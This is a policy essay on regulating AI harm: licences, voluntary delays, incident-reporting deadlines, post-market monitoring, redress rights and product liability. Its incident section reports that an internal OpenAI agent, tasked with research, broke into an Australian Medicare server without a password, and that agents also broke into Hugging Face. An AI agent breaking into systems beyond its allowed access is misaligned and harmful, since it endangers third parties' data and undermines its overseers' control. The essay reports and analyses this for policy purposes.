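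Some AI products already need a licence. California requires separate permits for testing driverless cars and for running them commercially, with conditions such as insurance and collision reports. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented information. A year of bad decisions by a hiring program is much harder to notice than an injured pedestrian, so an authority that licensed hiring programs would seldom have such clear grounds for suspending one.

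China has required something close to a licence since 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file their systems with the internet regulator if those systems could influence public opinion. The assessment covers politically forbidden content as well as ordinary safety, so the power to keep a product off the market can also serve censorship.

In the United States, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill would bar developers from deploying such models without taking part in a federal testing programme. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares advanced models to aircraft. He argues that the models should pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse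 a release. In November 2026 he extended this proposal to training and internal use.

Amodei's proposal is more a veto than a licence, because a model goes ahead unless the government stops it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, supports giving the government this power but expects contested judgement calls, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

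### Delay

A company can also choose to delay training a model. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay.

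The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later as a result, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Losing six weeks delays these capabilities by only a few days because research continues in the meantime, so the next run presumably starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Faster research drives his forecast, and a waiting period directly slows that research.

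| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for legislation. Comparing the waiting period with the training delay is a little unfair, because Lifland assumes that the waiting period applies throughout the coming acceleration, while the training delay happens once. For the longer period, he also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All his figures are medians of very wide ranges from a model of unprecedented events.

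The two to three days also measure an effect that wasn't Anthropic's main aim. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do more than eleven years of one person's work, and the delay was worthwhile if that work makes the next model safer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, because Anthropic set the higher standard and will decide when it has met it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the delay, Karpf (2026) argues that an industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and that bank supervisors matter only because governments can impose serious penalties. He notes that Amodei had not postponed Anthropic's stock market flotation despite his worries. A voluntary delay can also end whenever a competitor gets too close.

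Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and AI's benefits are great (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In July his colleagues proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

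### Costs, workarounds and unclear lines

Keeping a useful product off the market hurts the people it would have helped, and regulators seldom hear from them. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of a product, *t* the length of a delay in years, *L* the loss if a serious harm occurs, and Δ*P* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that harm. The delay is worth it if

$$\Delta P \times L > b \times t$$

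If a product brings benefits of €100 million a year, delaying it by six weeks costs about €11.5 million. If the harm would cost €1 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that harm by at least 1.15 percentage points. The calculation is easy for nudification apps, because almost nobody loses anything valuable and the ban exempts medical uses and images made with consent. For advanced models, nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the probability of harm (Δ*P*) or how large the loss would be (*L*), and much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about these two quantities.

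A restriction can also push the activity elsewhere. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and a delay of several years would use up all of it. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap, arguing that if safety needs years, only an agreement that includes China can provide them. Models with downloadable weights make the problem worse, because a licensing authority could refuse a closed model only for an open one to catch up within months.

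The argument that a ban just moves the activity abroad is weaker when the ban covers a particular use. A chain of shops in Lyon is subject to French law even if the program it uses is legal in Texas. Nudification sites are harder to catch because they can move abroad and keep their customers, so Shultz and colleagues would put duties on the app stores, payment firms and web hosts that the sites depend on. Those companies are easier to find, and many of them have more to lose.

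Licences may also protect the firms that can afford them from competition. If an application costs €2 million, a company with 10 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a start-up with 10,000 customers pays €200. Amodei's aviation comparison is open to this suspicion, since Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than its smaller competitors. An authority can charge small firms less and require licences only for dangerous capabilities. But EDRi is right that size is a poor guide to risk. Under the nudification ban, the lower fines for small companies apply to the very sites that do much of the harm.

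Vague wording adds to the advantage of firms with many lawyers. The nudification ban doesn't say how often an outcome must occur to count as "reproducible". If a chatbot makes a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, a company might call that an accident, but someone who keeps trying will probably get one. A fixed limit would be clearer, but a developer could then tune its filter to stay just below it, and people would look for prompts that the official test leaves out. The words "reasonable and adequate" at least let an authority take new tricks into account. Until the guidelines are final and courts have decided a few cases, companies that want to comply will have to guess what the ban allows.

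## Monitoring, incident reporting and rights after release

Once a product is on sale, people can correct residual harm only if they notice it, report it to a body with the power to act, find the cause, and repair or withdraw the system. An incident in Australia in 2026 left an unusually complete record of how long this can take.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed. It then found a way to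 run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. In July, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

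The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about it, for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told Australia, and for the last nine the Australian government knew but the Prime Minister's office didn't. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have saved 14 days, and a two-day deadline would have saved 27. Neither would have shortened the first period, because both deadlines start only when the company discovers the breach.

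OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and that its chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament.

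The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but also faults the government. Officials had good procedures for malicious attacks, but these weren't designed to recognise a novel incident in which an AI agent broke in during a research task. The review recommends considering mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. In November the government announced that it would require companies to report AI breaches and would create a regulator (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). The legislation is planned for 2027.

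By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders can't tell how many similar cases it missed or decided were too minor to describe.

### Who must hear about it, and how soon

The EU, California and New York have already adopted reporting rules. In the EU, *Article 73* of the AI Act covers high-risk systems such as hiring programs, and the Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

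| Rule | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
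| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, in which case the developer must alert a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours |

All these periods start when the company discovers the incident or concludes that one has occurred. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so a provider covered by it couldn't use OpenAI's reason for waiting.

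SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Office can already enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but not the chapter on monitoring and reporting, which includes Article 73 and has formally applied since August (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). But no hiring program counts as "high-risk" until December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until then.

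None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything, even if all of them had been in force and the breach had happened where they apply. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the market. This agent was internal, and the Act excludes research and testing before release, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer can also qualify if this markedly increases such a risk. The Code comes closest to requiring a report, with its five-day deadline for cyberattacks, but that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. None of the four rules requires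 a developer to inform the organisation its agent broke into.

Gomez and colleagues (2026), as reported by Schwab and colleagues, compare SB 53 with the AI Act and find three more gaps. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires companies to report near misses, or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The Medicare breach was arguably a near miss, since the same technique on a different server might have exposed patient records.

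A duty to report every near miss could give a regulator more reports than it could read, though. If one run in a million involved a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The regulator could instead ask for full reports on serious incidents and a quarterly count of the rest by type, so that it could still see whether any type was increasing.

### Looking for harm before anyone complains

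Detection took the longest in the Medicare case, and reporting deadlines don't speed it up. The European Commission's *Article 72* addresses detection more directly by requiring post-market monitoring. The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the duties for hiring programs begin.

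The article doesn't specify how much data is enough, though the amount matters a great deal. The provider of the hiring program forecast 100 wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications, or 1%. If the chain of shops re-examines 500 random applications a year and interviews the people the program rejected, it should find about five wrongful rejections if the forecast is right and 15 if the true rate is three times as high. The provider could promise to suspend the program at ten wrongful rejections. This trigger would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years if the forecast is right, and would catch the higher rate about 93% of the time. With only 50 applications, a trigger of two would miss the higher rate more than half the time.

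The interviews cost money, and the provider depends on the chain to conduct them, but waiting for complaints would reveal very little. The provider should also set the trigger in advance, for the same reason that developers of the largest models set their risk tiers.

Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". This could help detect correlated failures, but each provider sees only its own customers' data.

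### Who investigates, and who can switch a system off

After reporting a serious incident, the provider investigates it, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Having the provider investigate is quick, and the provider understands the system best, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

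Those measures can go as far as stopping sales (a withdrawal) or taking a system out of use (a recall). Under the AI Act, a recall includes disabling a system, which could take minutes if it runs on the provider's computers. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The Commission can require safeguards for a general-purpose model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it.

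If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, the authority must require measures to remove that risk, according to Article 82 in the 2024 text reproduced at Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*. Under EU product law, a product presents a risk when the danger exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended use. The provider's decision to accept a residual risk is therefore not final. Article 82 is one of the few places where the Act deals with residual harm directly. It sets no numerical threshold, so an authority would have to argue that 300 wrongful rejections are unacceptable, which it could do only if someone had counted them.

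### What doesn't count as an incident

Public databases collect events that companies have no duty to report. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707, dated 18 June (the American date), and links it to five press reports. Its *Government of Australia* page lists both the breach and a consultancy's A$439,000 report to an Australian ministry, which contained references to works that don't exist. Each case is one entry, so the yearly total counts the breach and the false references equally. The database is still useful for finding out how systems fail, and a developer could easily turn its entries into tests.

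Incident reporting is much worse at recording slow harm than sudden harm, because an entry needs a date, a system and somebody who noticed. The Medicare breach had all three, though nobody outside OpenAI could have recorded it before September. But if a hundred people each spend three extra months looking for work, no news story will report it.

Legal definitions have the same bias. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The last category is broad enough that a single rejection may qualify, if the hiring program rejects a woman because she took time off to have a baby. Rejecting 100 people because the program misreads job titles probably wouldn't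 qualify, since the law generally allows employers to make careless decisions. SB 53 goes further and counts catastrophic harm only if it comes from a single incident, which excludes cumulative harm.

Incident reporting suits societal harm poorly, as the fall in hiring of young French workers shows. The fall didn't happen on a particular day, so providers had no date from which to count the 15-day reporting deadline. The Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Clearer definitions will help companies decide what to report, but harm that doesn't involve a distinct incident needs another kind of monitoring.

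### Three ideas from environmental law

Pollution also builds up slowly, and people often can't prove that it hurt them in particular. Smuha therefore draws three mechanisms from EU environmental law, which protects the environment as a shared interest.

She starts with public oversight, including impact assessments that anyone can comment on. A public office that wanted to use AI in its decisions would assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying the system. It would publish the assessment on its website, consider the comments, and later let independent auditors examine the system in use.

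Her second mechanism is independent monitoring. Smuha proposes that a new or existing agency inform governments and the public about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the state of the environment. She concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks researchers can divide it into parts. For a benefits office, an agency might track how many decisions people appeal, how many appeals succeed and how long they take, before and after the office starts using AI. These figures wouldn't prove that AI caused a change, but they would show whether there was a change to explain.

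The third consists of rights that people can use without showing that they were personally harmed. The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, lets anyone request environmental information from public authorities, comment on decisions, and go to court to challenge decisions that ignored those rights or broke environmental law. Smuha proposes similar rights for AI. People could get information about the systems public authorities use (including those they buy from companies), have a say before an authority adopts one, and challenge the decision.

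The final AI Act adopts only parts of this. Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, and public bodies will have to put a summary in an EU database. But the Act includes no public comment stage and no duty to consider democracy or the rule of law as interests in their own right. Providers report incidents to national authorities, who pass them to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about general-purpose models. None of them is responsible for telling the public how AI is changing society. The most detailed figures on young American workers, for example, come from ADP, a private company.

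The Act's right to complain is its closest match to Smuha's third mechanism. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the authority. The European Commission's *Recital 170* extends this to "any natural or legal person", and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that complainants need no specific interest in the case. A charity could therefore complain about a nudification app that has never targeted its members. But the authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work, according to the text at RGPD's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*. A person who complains under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can sue the authority if it hasn't reported on the complaint within three months, but the AI Act has no such rule.

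Rights that anyone can use also have drawbacks. A trade union or a competitor could use them to delay a useful AI system for years, as opponents of a wind farm can do with environmental law. Smuha's proposals apply first to public authorities, where this objection is weaker. Citizens can't switch to another benefits office as they could to another shop, so they have a stronger claim to be consulted by it.

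### Asking for an explanation, contesting a decision

People whom a decision directly affects have stronger rights. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk systems, including hiring programs. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The chain of shops would have to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can create exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

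BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers can't challenge an unfair decision without knowing the reasons for it. But Article 86 creates no right to have the decision changed, so a rejected applicant who wants that has to use the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company may make such decisions because of a contract or explicit consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

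Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the hiring example, the provider may have taken the decision outside Article 22 by having a recruiter reread the low-ranked applications, and the people who were still wrongly rejected would then have lost their right to contest it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A recruiter who nearly always follows the program's ranking might not count as a human decision-maker, but the applicant would have to show that.

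Courts have also made explanations more useful. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Ola, a ride-hailing company, to explain to its drivers the logic behind its automated penalties and deductions. In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a refused phone contract, that a mathematical formula isn't an adequate explanation. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

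### Where claims fail

These rights help only people who manage to use them. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide seeking redress into four steps: starting a claim, choosing where to take it, collecting evidence, and responding to the outcome.

Many people never complain because they don't know that a program was involved. In February 2017, Pittsburgh police began using a program to predict crime, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper. Others know about the program but not about the pattern in its decisions. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants for being too old, though each rejection looked ordinary. One applicant exposed the pattern when she reapplied with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview.

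Choosing where to complain can be hard because a case may involve a company's complaints desk, an ombudsman, one or more regulators, and the courts. Companies also have little incentive to make their complaints procedures work. When people alleged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances, one customer reported that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, and a decent explanation might have made that clear much sooner. When a user described a disturbing exchange with an eating disorder charity's chatbot, one of the charity's executives at first accused the user of lying.

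People who challenge a decision made by an AI system usually need evidence that the other side holds. Teachers in Houston who risked dismissal over a computer's rating of their work couldn't check the rating, because the developer treated its algorithm as a trade secret. Challenges are even harder when several companies are involved, because each can blame the others (the "many hands" problem). Even people who win may not get back what they lost. When British exam authorities withdrew grades set by an algorithm in 2020, some pupils had already missed out on opportunities.

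Losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hiring program wrongly rejects 100 people in a year. Of these, 30 learn that a program was involved, 15 ask for an explanation, five get one that reveals the error, and two successfully contest the decision. Each right has worked for some people, but 98 of the wrongful rejections still stand.

Those 98 will not be a random sample. Claims take time, money and technical knowledge, and Pi and Proctor cite surveys in which people who were older, less educated, retired, widowed or living alone were especially reluctant to go to court. Errors that harm such people might even cost a company less than errors that harm lawyers. This is a serious problem with relying on individual rights, and better explanations alone won't solve it.

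### Acting together

Pi and Proctor propose letting people act as a group, partly because 100 people can share the cost of an expert that none could afford alone. A group can also find evidence that an individual would miss. If a hiring program misreads an applicant's foreign diploma, she learns only that she didn't get the job, but an organisation that collects 15 explanations may see that all 15 people trained abroad.

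The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved bodies such as consumer groups ask a court or authority to stop an illegal practice, or seek compensation for the people it harmed. They can enforce the AI Act this way. But the directive protects consumers, and a job applicant probably isn't acting as one. The GDPR gives applicants a better route. It lets them authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and EU countries can choose to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation.

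Group action can work without a court. The British pupils got their grades on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. They protested at once, and the government gave in within days. Rejected job applicants get their emails on different days and never meet, so they can't easily see a pattern. Publishing rejection rates by group might help them more than another individual right would, because a union or a journalist could spot the pattern for them.

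Regulators can also act for people who don't have a lawyer or don't know they have a claim. In 2020 Finnish police used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. The country's data protection ombudsman learned of this from the police in 2021. He ordered the police to inform the people concerned and to ask Clearview to delete the data.

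## Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a company compensate the people its AI system has already hurt, which a regulator's order to repair or withdraw the system doesn't do. It can also give the company a reason to prevent future injuries, as long as injured people have a realistic chance of winning a claim.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues over an injury generally has to prove that they suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, and that this fault or defect caused the damage. If one of the 100 people whom the hiring program wrongly rejects sued the provider, they would generally have to prove all three.

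In *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, Li distinguishes harm, meaning any disadvantage a person suffers, from damage, the part of it that the law will compensate. Many countries don't compensate lost money unless it follows from an injury to a person or to property, so a job applicant who loses three months' wages because a program rejected her may be unable to recover them. If the program discriminated against her, she could use equality law, though Li points out that German law limits some rejected applicants to three months' wages in compensation. When a platform manipulates its users, their loss of autonomy probably won't count as damage, and a voter normally can't claim money for a stolen election. Many cumulative harms go uncompensated for a more practical reason, since if a million people each waste ten minutes, hardly any of them will hire a lawyer.

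The claimant would also have to show that the provider was careless, but a court might well regard the provider's tests and safeguards as reasonable care. Fault-based liability therefore doesn't cover much of the residual harm that a careful provider accepts. A claim based on a defect has a similar limit, because a product can injure people without being defective. For example, a medicine with a rare side effect usually isn't defective if it has a proper warning and large benefits.

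Causation is often the hardest part. Suppose a fault in the program raises the rejection rate for qualified applicants from *r*₀ to *r*₁, and only ever adds rejections. The chance that a particular rejection is due to the fault is then

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

In American and British civil cases, a claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. If a fault in a screening program led to rejections, statistics alone can prove that it caused hers only if it more than doubled the rejection rate. Suppose it raised the rate from 20% to 25% among 2,000 qualified applicants, so that 100 more people were rejected. Each of the 500 rejected applicants has only a 20% chance of being one of those 100, so none of them can prove from the statistics that the fault caused their rejection. Running a claimant's application through a corrected program might help, though two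 equally fair programs can disagree about the same person.

Even complete information may not be enough to establish liability for a societal harm, as with the local newspaper whose closure no single AI product caused. Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. In 1980 California's highest court let a woman injured by the drug DES seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't find out which one had made the pills her mother took. This approach works when the products are interchangeable and the injury is clear, but AI cases seldom meet both conditions.

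### How liability changes spending on care

Strict liability requires a developer to pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas fault-based liability applies only if it was careless. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting rock and keeping wild animals such as tigers, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should treat frontier AI development the same way.

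Suppose a chatbot gives advice on medicine doses, and each injury it causes costs €20,000. Assume also that every injured person files a claim and that the courts regard standard tests as reasonable care.

| Care taken | Yearly cost of care | People injured | Cost of injuries | Developer's total, fault rule | Developer's total, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100 | €2.0m | €2.0m | €2.0m |
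| Standard tests | €0.2m | 50 | €1.0m | €0.2m | €1.2m |
| Tests and a second program that checks doses | €0.5m | 25 | €0.5m | €0.5m | €1.0m |
| Tests, second program and a pharmacist | €1.4m | 10 | €0.2m | €1.4m | €1.6m |

Under the fault rule, the developer stops at standard tests, and 50 people are injured without compensation. Under the strict rule, the developer also buys the second program because that is now its cheapest option. This leaves 25 people injured, and the developer compensates them.

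A court could reach the same result under a fault rule by finding the developer careless for skipping the second program, since it costs €300,000 and prevents €500,000 of harm. Weil doubts that courts look so closely. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the journey was worth the risk. He thinks a developer that performs the usual tests will probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards wouldn't hold.

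The advantage of strict liability depends on people claiming, however. Let *q* be the share of the harm that the developer ends up paying for. The second program is then worth buying, in millions of euros, only if

$$0.5 + 0.5q < 0.2 + 1.0q$$

so *q* has to exceed 60%. Between 20% and 60%, the developer stops at standard tests, and below 20% it doesn't test at all. The fault rule holds up better here, because standard tests remove the developer's whole liability instead of half of it, and so pay for themselves once *q* exceeds 10%. At the 2% success rate in the earlier hiring example, neither rule would buy any care.

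Strict liability can also drive a useful product off the market. If the dosing chatbot earns €900,000 a year, it can't cover €1 million of costs and its developer will shut it down, even if it saves patients far more than that in ways they don't pay for. Weil answers that if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to carry on at higher prices, but this is true only to the extent that developers can charge for the benefits.

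### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but giving a product away does not by itself exempt a company.

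Suppose the dosing chatbot's advice puts a man in hospital. He has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The teachers in Houston who couldn't check the computer's rating of their work had no such help. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

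Claimants will get less from the presumption about safety rules at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

A developer also stays responsible for software it still controls. It can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. It can't exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it because an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative.

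The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. The old €500 deductible for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But only people can claim, not companies, and lost wages or savings count only if they result from one of the listed kinds of damage. The rejected job applicant therefore gets nothing under the directive. According to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money. ActuIA adds that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from the bank's own agent.

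Victims may also go uncompensated for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the developer controlled the product. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make the presumptions easier to use, though a court may have to decide whether the directive allows it.

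Member states had until 9 December to pass laws implementing the directive, and several were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German rules for apps, AI systems and lost data that begin on 9 December. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. Someone injured in a country without a new law normally can't sue a company under the directive itself, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

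### Should following the safety rules be a defence?

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a developer is not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Showing that the product complied with the law is not enough. A hiring or medical program can meet every risk management requirement in Article 9 of the AI Act and still be defective.

Companies have a reasonable case for a broader defence. They can plan around a rule more easily than around a judge's decision years later, and a regulator can consider everyone a product helps, while a court considers only the person it hurt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted this argument for some medical devices, barring most state-law claims over those that the Food and Drug Administration had individually reviewed and approved.

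The provider of a hiring program sets its own limit on acceptable harm and certifies itself, so a complete defence would in effect let it decide how much harm it may cause without paying. The defence makes more sense after an independent authority has examined the product, but even then injured people would need another source of compensation, such as a no-fault scheme.

Best practice is also a weak standard because following it may not make a system safe. In a 2024 letter about a Californian bill, Anthropic supported holding a company liable if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and so contributed to a catastrophe. Weil replies that nobody has solved the technical problem of making advanced AI safe, so a company could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Sometimes the responsible choice is to wait, but a developer has little financial reason to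 do so if documenting its compliance protects it from liability.

### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of AI to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's output. This might have helped the rejected job applicant if national law recognised her loss. Li notes that the directive would not have recognised new kinds of damage.

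Governments and companies objected that the proposed AI Liability Directive overlapped with the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. Meanwhile, the European Commission had begun to focus on simplifying digital law. In February 2025 it announced that it saw no foreseeable agreement on the proposal and intended to withdraw it. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

The incidents with AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument over AI liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centrist parties are split over whether to bring liability rules back. A Green member told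 colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, but it is harder to decide who should pay when an agent empties a bank account or a program wrongly turns people away.

### Proving harm across a group

American law relies more on private lawsuits, and it lets many people sue together. Suing together can help people prove harm as well as save money on lawyers. In the example above, none of the 500 rejected applicants could prove that she would have been hired without the fault, but the group could prove that about 100 of them would have been.

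If each of the 100 lost €7,500, the total harm is €750,000. A court could make the provider pay that amount and divide it equally among all 500, giving each €1,500. The provider would then pay for the harm it did, but the people it harmed would get a fifth of their losses, and the other 400 would get money they weren't owed. The provider would pay €3.75 million, five times the harm, if the court presumed causation for everyone, and nothing if it required individual proof. In the 1980s, the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed proportional payments for people exposed to toxic products, but American courts have mostly been unwilling to order them without legislation.

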